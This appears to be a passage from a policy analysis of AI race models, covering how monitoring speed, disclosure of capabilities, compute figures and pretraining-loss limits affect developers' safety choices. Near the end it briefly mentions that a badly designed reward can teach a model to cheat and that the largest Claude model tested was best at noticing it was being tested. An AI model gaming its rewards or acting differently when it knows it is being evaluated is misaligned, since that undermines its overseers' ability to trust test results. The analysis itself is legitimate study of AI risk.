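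We can see why no firm passes the ceiling by reasoning backwards. If only one firm is still active at the ceiling, it stops, because going further isn't worth the risk even against a rival that has stopped. If both are active, either can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. Continuing past the ceiling is worse than stopping, since it brings more risk and the rival may also continue. So both stop, without an agreement or any threat of punishment. The argument also works for more than two firms.

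The ceiling may still be a dangerous place to stop. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25%, and the hazard starts at 10% a year and grows at a rate of 40%. The hazard reaches 50%, and both firms stop, after

(1/0.4) × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 4.0 years.

Perfect monitoring ends this race, but by then the chance that a disaster has happened is 63%. Even the firms would stop earlier if they could choose a date together, because they would also count the damage each does to the other's profits. They would stop when the hazard reached 25%, which takes 2.3 years and carries a 31% risk of disaster.

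### When news of a stop arrives late

Real monitoring takes time, so Fudenberg and Koh let news of a stop arrive at random, at a rate ω. The average detection lag, meaning the time between a stop and the rival learning of it, is then 1/ω. Until the news arrives, the rival pulls ahead of the firm that stopped, and the danger continues.

Their main example begins when the race has already reached the ceiling, so both firms would like to stop together immediately. It has four other quantities:

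- r = 0.1 is the rate at which firms discount future profits.
- λ = 1 is the hazard, now constant, so a disaster takes one unit of time on average if anyone keeps going.
- α = 0.5 is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits.
- β = 0.25 is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

All values below are multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time. If both firms stop at once, each gets 1/r, or 10. If both race forever, each gets 1/(r + λ − α + β), or about 1.18. If only one firm ever stops, it gets 1/(r + λ + β), or about 0.74.

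Stopping first is therefore a gamble between 0.74 and something much better, and faster news improves the odds. Against a rival that will stop only once it hears the news, the gamble beats racing on when ω is above

rα/(λ − α + β) = (0.1 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1/15.

Below 1/15, endless racing is an equilibrium because neither firm gains by stopping if it expects the other to continue. Endless racing makes disaster certain, but the firms could also stop together. Above 1/15, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, unless disaster strikes first.

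This threshold is surprisingly low. At ω = 1/15, the average lag is 15 units of time, while a disaster takes one unit on average. A firm that stops first therefore has a 1 in 16 chance that its rival will notice before disaster strikes. That small chance of safety makes stopping as good as racing on, because racing is worth so little here. A higher hazard lowers the threshold further. Faster profit growth raises it, and so does impatience, because the reward for stopping first comes later.

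Even above the threshold, the firms might not stop at the ceiling. Each wants the other to stop first, since the firm that stops second gets extra progress and a weaker rival. This is a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by continuing and each hopes the other will give up.

Faster detection shortens the contest because it reduces the gain from holding out. A firm that outlasts its rival gains only during the detection lag, and when detection is fast that gain is about 7.5/ω in the example. Meanwhile, each firm loses about 7.5 for each unit of time that both keep racing. If ω is 10, the gain from outlasting the rival is about 0.75, which justifies only about a tenth of a unit of time spent racing. If ω is 20, both figures halve. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that, with fast enough monitoring and some limits on how profits and risks behave, the expected overshoot past the ceiling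 is at most proportional to the average lag.

### When each firm doubts the other

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival is rational and will stop once it sees a reason to. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm may instead be one that never stops. The trust odds are the probability that a rival is rational divided by the probability that it will never stop. Odds of 0.09 mean that each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being rational.

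Two rational firms can avoid endless racing through a joint stop, in which both stop on a date they both expect, without waiting for news that the other has stopped. Or one firm can stop first and the other can follow when it finds out. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner.

But faster detection undermines the joint stop. When the date comes, each firm is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Slow detection discourages this, because a firm that waits for proof prolongs the danger long after its rival has stopped. Faster detection shortens that extra period of danger, which makes waiting more tempting, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

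At trust odds of 0.09, a firm that stops while its rival never does loses 1.18 − 0.74, or about 0.44. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit when the rival is rational is at least 0.44/0.09, or about 4.84. In a joint stop, that benefit is the loss a firm avoids by not waiting for proof. For a firm that stops first, it is the gain from having a rational rival follow.

| Detection rate (ω) | Average lag | Cost avoided in a joint stop | Gain from stopping first | Result at trust odds of 0.09 |
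|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 5.56 | 1.25 | A joint stop is possible, but so is endless racing |
| 1 | 1 | 3.13 | 3.50 | Every equilibrium is endless racing |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.92 | 5.09 | Stopping first can pay, so endless racing is no longer certain |

The joint stop fails once ω rises past about 0.43, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only past about 1.79. Between these values, disaster is certain in every equilibrium. A regulator who cut the average lag from 3.3 units to 1 would therefore remove the only safe outcome, and would have to cut the lag to below about 0.56 to get any benefit. Even instant detection would guarantee only that the probability of two rational firms racing for ever is at most about 30%.

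In this example, the reversal happens only when trust is very low, with each firm thinking its rival is between 7% and 12% likely to be rational (trust odds of about 0.074 to 0.132, by Fudenberg and Koh's formulas). Above that range, faster detection never makes endless racing the only equilibrium. Below it, the joint stop was never possible, and below about 5% no detection speed helps.

If firms were right to put the chance that their rival is rational at 8%, monitoring would hardly matter either way. The chance that both are rational would be less than 1%, and a single firm that never stops is enough to cause a disaster. The reversal does serious harm mainly when both firms are willing to stop but badly underestimate each other, which could easily be true of two hostile governments.

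The range also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, all else equal, the same formulas put the reversal between about 34% and 42%. Waiting for proof is less risky when the danger is lower, so a joint stop needs more trust. Rivals could quite plausibly doubt each other that much, so the qualification applies beyond cases of extreme distrust.

Monitoring might also change the trust odds, which are fixed at the start of the model. If a developer has kept to smaller limits under inspection for several years, its rivals have some reason to expect that it would stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about building confidence is more relevant here than a simple call for faster detection.

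### What the result depends on

Fudenberg and Koh's conclusions are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues because the competitors in the two models learn different things. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm knows that the two are level while they race, but may not know whether the other has stopped. The firms also can't go faster by cutting corners, as Armstrong and colleagues' teams can, because the hazard depends only on how advanced the technology is. Fast news of a stop could therefore help end a race even if publishing each side's capability would make it more dangerous.

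Tan is more sceptical of pauses and expects voluntary ones to fail because they leave the rewards for winning unchanged. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, good monitoring can end the race without changing those rewards. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what a firm loses by being second. Tan assumes that the second competitor gets almost nothing. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops first keeps its existing business and loses ground only until its rival notices. If a few months of secret progress could bring lasting dominance, detection would have to be faster than the breakout, and a threshold as lenient as 1/15 would be misleading.

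The model also assumes that news of a stop is always true. In practice, someone can fake compliance, as the men in the Super Micro case allegedly did, and satellite pictures can't confirm that a data centre has stopped training. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists verifying claims about AI systems between countries as an open technical problem, and says that solving it will also take expertise in designing institutions. For some promises, ω may currently be close to zero.

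Unlike real developers, the firms in this model agree on how large the hazard is. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.3 when its profits grow at a rate of 0.5. It will continue even after it sees its rival stop, because it thinks further progress is worth the risk. It looks to its rival like a competitor that never stops. Faster detection cannot fix this, although shared evidence about the danger might.

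In the model, stopping also removes all the danger, because all the risk comes from development and none from use. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that stays at its highest level after both firms stop. A firm then has less reason to stop, because stopping only keeps the danger from growing. In the illustration with a ceiling at 4.0 years, a firm continuing alone would then never choose to stop, even with perfect monitoring. The case for monitoring is therefore weaker if AI models already in use, or already stolen, remain dangerous.

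Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms cannot restart, because rebuilding teams and infrastructure may be very costly, and they leave restarts to future work. But a company that pauses a training run keeps its chips and can put its staff on other projects, so it might resume within days. Rivals would need continuing proof that it was still stopped, and a single report would be worth much less. On the other hand, being able to restart would make it less risky to stop first, because a firm could go back to racing if nobody followed.

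The premise that firms are equal may be the hardest to give up. Fudenberg and Koh say the disaster can be thought of as happening when the most advanced technology crosses an unknown threshold. If a leader has reached a certain level without disaster, a laggard could catch up to that level without adding risk. The laggard would have little reason to stop just because the leader had, and a leader who foresaw this would be less willing to stop. To judge how much it would give up by stopping, the leader would need information about position, specifically how far behind its rival was.

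## The case that it depends on how close and how hostile the rivals are

When Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing capabilities can make a race safer if the rivals turn out to be far apart and more dangerous if they turn out to be close.

### Adding luck

A team's performance, k, is still its capability minus its safety level, but team 1 now wins with probability

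exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how surely a small lead in performance wins it. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever the teams do. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the original model returns.

In the earlier race, the leader has a capability of 3.9 and the laggard has 3.7. If both take the same precautions, the leader's 0.2 advantage means it wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 98% of the time at m = 20.

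Luck also changes how much safety the teams give up. The table compares the close race with the earlier one between 3 and 1.5, using the model's equations for public information with an enmity of 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's chance with a 0.2 lead and equal precautions | Disaster risk, 3.9 against 3.7 | Disaster risk, 3 against 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 4% | 5% |
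| 5 | 73% | 58% | 2% |
| 20 | 98% | 83% | under 0.1% |
| No luck | 100% | 80% | 0% |

At m = 1 neither team cuts safety, because a small cut barely improves its chances of winning. By m = 5 the close rivals have given up more than half their safety. The wide race stays fairly safe throughout, but the laggard, which was harmless in the original model, now adds some risk because at m = 5 it takes few precautions and wins about 3% of the time.

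The close race is slightly more dangerous at m = 20 than with no luck because the laggard, the more reckless of the two, still wins about a quarter of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues notice the same small dip in risk in their simulations. Otherwise risk mostly rises with decisiveness. They prove that it always does both under no information and under private information, unless the risk is zero.

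### Two effects of publishing capabilities

Publishing can raise or lower the same leader's safety, depending on its rival. Suppose the capability range is 1.44, the enmity is 0.9, the decisiveness is 4 and the leader's capability is 1.3. Under private information, the leader sets its safety at 0.82 regardless of its rival.

- Against a rival at 0.3, publishing both capabilities lets the leader raise its safety to 1. The disaster risk falls from 22% to 10%.
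- Against a rival at 1.2, publishing makes the leader lower its safety to 0.59, and the rival goes lower still. The risk rises from 21% to 44%.

A regulator who has to choose a disclosure rule before knowing the gap between rivals needs the average over all possible pairs. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot this average for a capability range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. In that case, public information is safer when m is below about 6, and private information is safer above that.

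An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, gives figures for one point on each side. When decisiveness (m) is 4, the risk is 36% under private information and 31% under public. When it is 7, the risk is 45% under private information and 47% under public. (The text gives the enmity for these figures as 0.2, but the model's formulas reproduce them at 0.9.) Publishing therefore changes the average risk by only a few percentage points in either direction, while raising decisiveness from 4 to 7 adds about 9 points under private information and 16 under public.

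The reversal happens because luck reduces the incentive to undercut more when rivals know they are close. If a tiny advantage decides the race, each rival has a strong incentive to undercut the other, and even a moderate amount of luck removes much of it. Under private information, teams are already uncertain who will win, so additional luck changes their decisions less.

A decisiveness of 6 is already high in this race. Two teams drawn from a range of 1.44 are 0.48 apart on average, and a leader with that advantage would win about 95% of the time if both teams took equal precautions. So publishing can be the safer policy even when the better team is a strong favourite.

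But the crossing at 6 is specific to those values. With a capability range of 4 and an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give a risk of about 21% under public information and 7% under private at m = 5. The average capability gap is then 1.33, which makes the leader almost certain to win at that level of decisiveness. A regulator should therefore ask whether a typical lead is enough to win, which depends on the size of the gap as well as on m.

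In the case shown in the figure, private information also loses its advantage when luck plays no part. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give a risk of 49.5% either way. Secrecy helps in this case only when the race is highly decisive but still leaves some room for luck.

### Why learning your own capability doesn't help

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, at every level of decisiveness, the race is on average at least as risky when each team knows only its own capability (private information) as when no team knows any capability (no information). One reason is that a team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win, so it will seldom face the consequences of the risks it takes. An uninformed team has an even chance of being the stronger one, so it has more reason to be careful.

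The proof also shows that even the strongest informed team is no more careful than an uninformed one. This is easiest to check when luck plays no part. An uninformed team then sets its safety at μ/(2e) and the strongest informed team at μ/(1 + e), each capped at 1. Since enmity (e) is never above 1, the informed team's safety can't be higher.

Among informed teams, the stronger ones give up more of their advantage for safety, so the teams' performances end up closer together than their capabilities. A team that cuts safety slightly therefore overtakes more rivals than it would if every team took the same precautions. This makes strong teams less careful than one might expect.

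### Hostility

How much a known rival matters depends on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose two teams know that they are exactly level, and both have a safety level of s. If one of them cuts safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. By the same reasoning as in the original model without information, the cut gains it es × mε/4 and costs it ε/2. These balance at s = 2/(me), so

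disaster risk = 1 − 2/(me), or 0 while m × e is 2 or less.

At m = 6, the risk is 67% for an enmity of 1, 33% for an enmity of 0.5, and zero for an enmity of 0.3. Two developers who would not much mind losing to each other can therefore learn that they are evenly matched without reducing safety at all, even in a fairly decisive race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity might be high. The competitors may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may give the winner so much power that losing would be dangerous. Two governments that are bitter rivals would have little reason to cut corners on the next fighter jet, since coming second would do them little harm. But they might cut corners on an AI system that they expect to decide the balance of power.

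Hostility matters more in the version of the model where the loser can also cause a disaster. The effect is easiest to see when nobody knows any capabilities. If the winner accounts for a share γ of overall safety, each team's level is multiplied by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

provided it was already below the maximum. When winner and loser count equally, safety falls by half at an enmity of 1 but only by a tenth at an enmity of 0.2.

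Under private information, if losing teams can also cause disasters, the weakest teams become more careful unless enmity is at its maximum, because their choices matter even when they lose. Moderately strong teams become the riskiest, and they win more often. In a summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that policymakers should in this case pay more attention to highly capable developers and less to weak ones.

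A team may also fear disaster less than its rival does. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may care less about disasters than democracies do, and find that a democracy racing against an autocracy would choose less safety than it would against another democracy. A careful AI company would respond to a reckless competitor in the same way, because the mechanism doesn't depend on the type of government.

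### What the model takes as given

The teams in this model don't choose what to reveal, but real developers do. A company might publish its progress to discourage rivals or hide it to avoid provoking them. A disclosure law would override some of those choices, but the model doesn't show which information would have come out without the law.

The model also assumes that decisiveness is fixed and that both teams know its value. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that decisiveness can rise as a technology matures, as they think happened with the atomic bomb. The same reporting rule could then make a race safer in its early years and more dangerous in its final months.

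Two developers may also disagree about decisiveness. Suppose one thinks the race is still largely a matter of luck, but believes its rival thinks a small lead will settle it. It will expect the rival to cut safety, and may cut its own in response. Monitoring compute would not correct this, because the developers disagree about the technology, not about who has how much compute. The paper warns that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can raise risk for a similar reason.

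Finally, the teams can't make agreements. The paper acknowledges that information could play a different role if they could, since each side might then make its own restraint depend on the other's. Fudenberg and Koh study this situation, where the useful information is about conduct. Emery-Xu and colleagues also see room for bargains in which a leader shares technology with a laggard that agrees not to race, but they don't model them.

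### When a laggard gambles and when it waits

So far, each team has chosen its level of safety once and could not wait until it understood the technology better. The option to wait is central to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In every period, it has a fixed chance of moving up a level and decides whether to deploy the technology now or wait. The risk of disaster is δ₀ if it deploys the most powerful version it can build, but only δ₁ if it deploys a version one level below its knowledge, because it understands that version better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it wins without risk. A state's payoff falls by e if it loses and by 1 if there is a disaster.

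Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The laggard can deploy only a basic version, at the higher risk δ₀. If it reached level 2, it could deploy an equally powerful version at the lower risk δ₁. Catching up might therefore make the laggard more careful.

Whether it does depends on enmity and on how good the basic version is. Let P be the probability that an attempt with the basic version ends the race, either by winning it or by causing a disaster. Stafford and colleagues find three cases:

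- If e × P is at most 2δ₁, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.
- If e × P is above 2δ₁ but no higher than a threshold τ, the laggard waits unless it catches up. A tie is then more dangerous than a gap.
- If e × P is above τ, the laggard gambles on the basic version. A gap is then more dangerous than a tie.

The first boundary comes from comparing the expected losses from waiting and deploying. If tied states both wait, each has an even chance of being beaten, so its expected loss is e/2. A state that deploys the basic version takes a risk of δ₁ to avoid that loss with probability P. Waiting is at least as good as deploying if δ₁ ≥ P × e/2, or equivalently e × P ≤ 2δ₁.

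The threshold τ is between 2δ₁ and 1 − σ₂ − δ₀ + δ₁, where σ₂ is the probability that an attempt with the level 2 version neither wins nor causes a disaster. In one of the draft's examples, δ₀ is 11%, δ₁ is 1% and σ₂ is 75%, so τ is between 0.02 and 0.15. If the basic version ends the race in 12% of attempts, both states wait as long as enmity is at most about 0.17.

The paper proves this pattern for races in which δ₁ is low enough, δ₀ is neither too low nor too high, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. These conditions are not necessary, and the pattern also appears in the paper's calculations for a wide range of other values. Where a race has several equilibria, the paper uses the one with the lowest risk, so real states that fail to coordinate could face a higher risk.

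A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile and close enough to have a real chance of winning. A weak laggard would gain little from gambling, and a less hostile one can accept losing, so both wait. A hostile laggard can also make the leader more reckless, because the leader may hurry to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

A tie looks much safer in this model than in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Here, tied states can each hope to reach the safe version first, while the teams in that model choose only once and can get ahead only by cutting safety. Which model fits AI better depends partly on whether waiting makes systems safer. If developers learn to control a system mainly by spending more time on it, a close race could be safer than Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest.

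The draft doesn't compare disclosure with secrecy, because both states in it always know each other's level. But it suggests that news of a gap is not always reassuring. A hostile laggard that wrongly believed it was level might wait, but could start gambling once accurate figures showed it was behind.

In this model, making a technology slightly safer can increase the overall risk of the race, because the laggard may no longer hold back. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, everyone deploys the most powerful version they have when its disaster risk is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, so the overall risk falls even though the technology is more dangerous. Lowering enmity, by contrast, never increases the minimum risk.

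### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Its main findings concern the number of firms and how much each has to spend, so they don't overturn these results about information. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do more harm than good.

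According to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down as well. This result bears on monitoring because competitors would need information about the firm's conduct to rely on its commitment.

### How decisive is a lead in AI?

Nobody can measure m for AI directly, but it depends partly on how predictable progress is. *Information Hazards in AI Races* argues that a race is more decisive if developers can reach transformative AI by scaling up known algorithms, because the developer with more resources can then be fairly sure of winning. If they still need unpredictable new ideas, a smaller competitor might find one first.

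A lead could also become decisive if it helps the leader pull further ahead. If AI systems do a large share of AI research, the developer with the best systems will improve them fastest. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that a country only months behind might never catch up. On this view, both decisiveness and enmity are high, because a small lead is enough to win and the loser never recovers.

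*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a model to explore when this would happen. The model tracks the gaps between two economic blocs in AI quality, deployment and hardware over 20 years. The blocs converged in about a fifth of 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about half, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's, and 96% of those cases involved AI progress that reinforced itself.

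Whether a lead lasted depended mainly on the feedback that followed it, and less on the length of the head start. With quick investment, extending the head start from 3 months to 24 barely changed the share of races that converged, from 20% to 22%, but it raised the share that reached a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%.

These shares depend partly on the range of values Sytsma chose for the strength of the technology feedback, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma draws this value evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, where a positive number means that a lead in quality reinforces itself. More than 60% of the simulations therefore begin with self-reinforcing progress. The range also leaves out very fast imitation. At −0.30, a quality gap takes more than two years to halve if nothing else affects it, and a follower would need a value of about −1.4 to halve it every six months.

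The top of the range shows how much depends on imitation. Sytsma starts from estimates that AI software progress doubles effective compute about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and that automated research could make it several times faster. If only the leader has automated its research, and this makes progress four times as fast, the gap grows at a yearly rate of

share of the speed-up the leader keeps × share of software progress that matters × (4 − 1) × 1.4.

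With 0.25 for the first share and 0.5 for the second, the rate is about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. The 0.25 already assumes that three-quarters of the speed-up leaks to the follower or otherwise fails to last. If only a twentieth of the speed-up lasted, the rate would be about 0.1.

Followers have many ways to keep that share low. They can study a rival's products, hire its staff, or learn from its success that an approach works. Ding's Navier–Stokes case suggests that a company can react within days, although catching up may take longer.

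Hardware takes longer to copy than ideas. Sytsma collects construction times of about 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. A developer that is behind on ideas might catch up in months, while one that is short of chips could stay behind for years. If a shortage of chips holds followers back, the race is more decisive than the speed of imitation suggests.

Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that leading AI companies regularly published capability results and still invested significantly in safety research. They take this as a sign that the original model overstated the danger. But the companies may have thought the finish line was still far away, and their restraint at that stage is weak evidence of what they would do if they expected a few months' lead to decide the race.

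The case for openness about position is therefore strongest while new ideas matter and followers can copy them quickly. It would weaken if one developer automated its research well before the others, or if everyone came to believe that the largest training run would win. In the second case, compute figures would also show much more clearly who was ahead, so a law requiring their publication would reveal the most about position when rivals had the most reason to react badly. If progress came mainly from unexpected ideas, publishing the figures would be less dangerous, partly because they would show much less about who was likely to win.

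## Whether compute figures show who is ahead

In the race models, publishing capabilities is dangerous because each team learns how capable its rival is. Compute monitoring would show a developer only how many operations or chips its rival uses, and there is strong evidence that this can be a poor guide to capability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

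Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but much of it goes into experiments and making training data. A Chinese report on the article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26, even if it did nothing to slow its research. California and New York use the same number as their legal threshold.

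### How outsiders got it wrong

Vladimir Nesov, who posts such estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov revised the guess a day after Kaplan's article, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The method estimates how many parameters the model uses at a time from the price of using the model, a likely profit margin and the efficiency of the chips. It then calculates the total with the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each fragment of text.

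Nesov had assumed 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. The new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens.

- Old: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^26
- New: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^25

Neither change looks large, but together they cut the estimate to a quarter of its original value, which is below the legal threshold. A training-run report would have prevented this error because the developer knows both numbers.

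Nesov also points out that "most" allows exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, so its strongest models could still be the ones trained with the most compute.

### What a lead in methods is worth

Even an exact count leaves out how much a developer gets from each operation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A developer whose methods are t months ahead of its rival's can therefore match a rival that uses

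6^(t/12)

times as much compute. A six-month lead offsets a shortfall of about 2.4 times, the square root of 6.

In the example of the two imagined companies, the regulator published training runs of 3 × 10^26 and 10^26 operations. At this rate of progress, a threefold advantage in compute is equivalent to about 7.4 months of progress in methods, but the published figures don't show whose methods are better. If the smaller company's methods are six months ahead, the larger company leads by only 1.4 months overall. If they are a year ahead, the smaller company leads by 4.6 months. If the larger company's methods are six months ahead, it leads by 13.4 months.

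The sixfold rate matters a great deal here, but it is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public model designs and training data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A threefold advantage in compute would then equal almost 21 months of efficiency gains, and the published figures would be a fairly good guide to who is ahead.

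That rate is probably too low for leading developers. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the legal threshold, and many improvements help significantly only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10^20 operations and by 4 times at 10^25. A company with small runs may therefore gain less from the same discovery than a company with large ones, so a lead in methods isn't a fixed multiplier on compute.

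### What a wrong reading does to a race

Compute figures can make distant rivals look close. Suppose one company reports 1.2 × 10^26 operations and another reports 10^26, and the first company's methods are also six months ahead. Judged by compute alone, the first company leads by 1.2 months, but its true lead is 7.2 months. The leader knows how good its own methods are but not how good its rival's are, so it may well believe the figures. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues with an enmity of 1, a leader that is 1.2 points ahead can be completely safe. If both teams think the gap is 0.2 points, the leader gives up four-fifths of its safety, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 80%.

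Compute figures can also make close rivals look far apart, for example when the smaller of the imagined companies has methods six months ahead. Suppose the true gap in the model is 0.2 and both teams read it as 1.2. The leader then takes every precaution. The laggard thinks it cannot win, so in the model it has no reason either to keep its precautions or to drop them. If it keeps its safety above 0.8, the leader wins safely and the mistake has done some good. If it drops every precaution, it wins and its AI causes a disaster.

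Developers who know how unreliable the figures are should react less to them. If either company's methods could be up to six months ahead of the other's, a report that one company has three times as much compute shows only that it is ahead by between 1.4 and 13.4 months. That range is hardly precise enough for a laboratory to judge whether it has time for another month of tests. However, politicians and investors may be less cautious than the laboratory's engineers, and they can press it to hurry.

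### Chips owned and chips spent on research

The size of a training run is at best evidence of where a developer ranks now. A developer's total stock of chips is better evidence of what it could do next, but it is hard for outsiders to estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives rough estimates for the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

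| Company | H100 equivalents owned or rented | Part that served its frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | probably a little under half |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | unclear, but probably less than OpenAI had |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | all |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | all |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | all |

A ranking of the companies by their chips would have put Google far ahead and Meta second. But on Epoch AI's public index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's best model of December 2025 scored 155 and Google's scored 153, a difference within the margin of error. Although Anthropic had about 70% of OpenAI's power capacity at the time, according to an internal OpenAI memo, by November 2026 Anthropic's best public model was ahead of OpenAI's on Anthropic's own version of the index.

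The company that owns a chip may also not be the one using it. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic. A location check would correctly find those chips in Memphis, in a building owned by one of Anthropic's competitors, but it would not show who was using them. Compute figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so a six-month-old figure would have been about half the current one.

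A developer's future rank depends most on the share of its compute that it spends on research, which is even harder to find out. Two companies with a million chips each look identical in a registry. If one uses 20% of them for experiments and the other 60%, the second can run three times as many experiments and will probably have better methods next year. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% to 80% of all AI progress, with compute for experiments as one of its inputs. Satellite pictures can't show how a company divides its compute, so an inspector would need the company's own records of what each job was for.

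### Whether loss is a better measure

Kaplan was replying to OpenAI, which had published a different measure of progress, pretraining loss, two weeks earlier. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how bad its predictions are. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

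*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

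Pachocki acknowledged that publishing this information "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the industry's need for shared safety measures mattered more. Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, and Kaplan then published Anthropic's loss curve in return. Anthropic did not visibly speed up in response, but a few weeks are too short to prove much, and both companies were already talking about slowing down.

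Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves do not show which company is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's first Claude model had a loss of 0.313, far below anything OpenAI has reached on its own scale, but it was not a better model than GPT-6.2 Astra.

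Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table lists the OpenAI models' losses and their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index, as 凤凰网 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
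| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the much more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same problem over a longer period. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that time must have come after pretraining.

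Kaplan also argues that a developer could worsen its loss at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for good predictions of raw text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be highly capable but would have infinite perplexity. An auditor would catch that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. The leader in a race could therefore use its loss figures to look less advanced than it is.

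Kaplan's last reason is that a limit on loss would lead developers to put more reinforcement learning on top of smaller base models, which could be more dangerous because a single badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, misbehaviour fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at noticing when it was being tested.

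### What rivals know already

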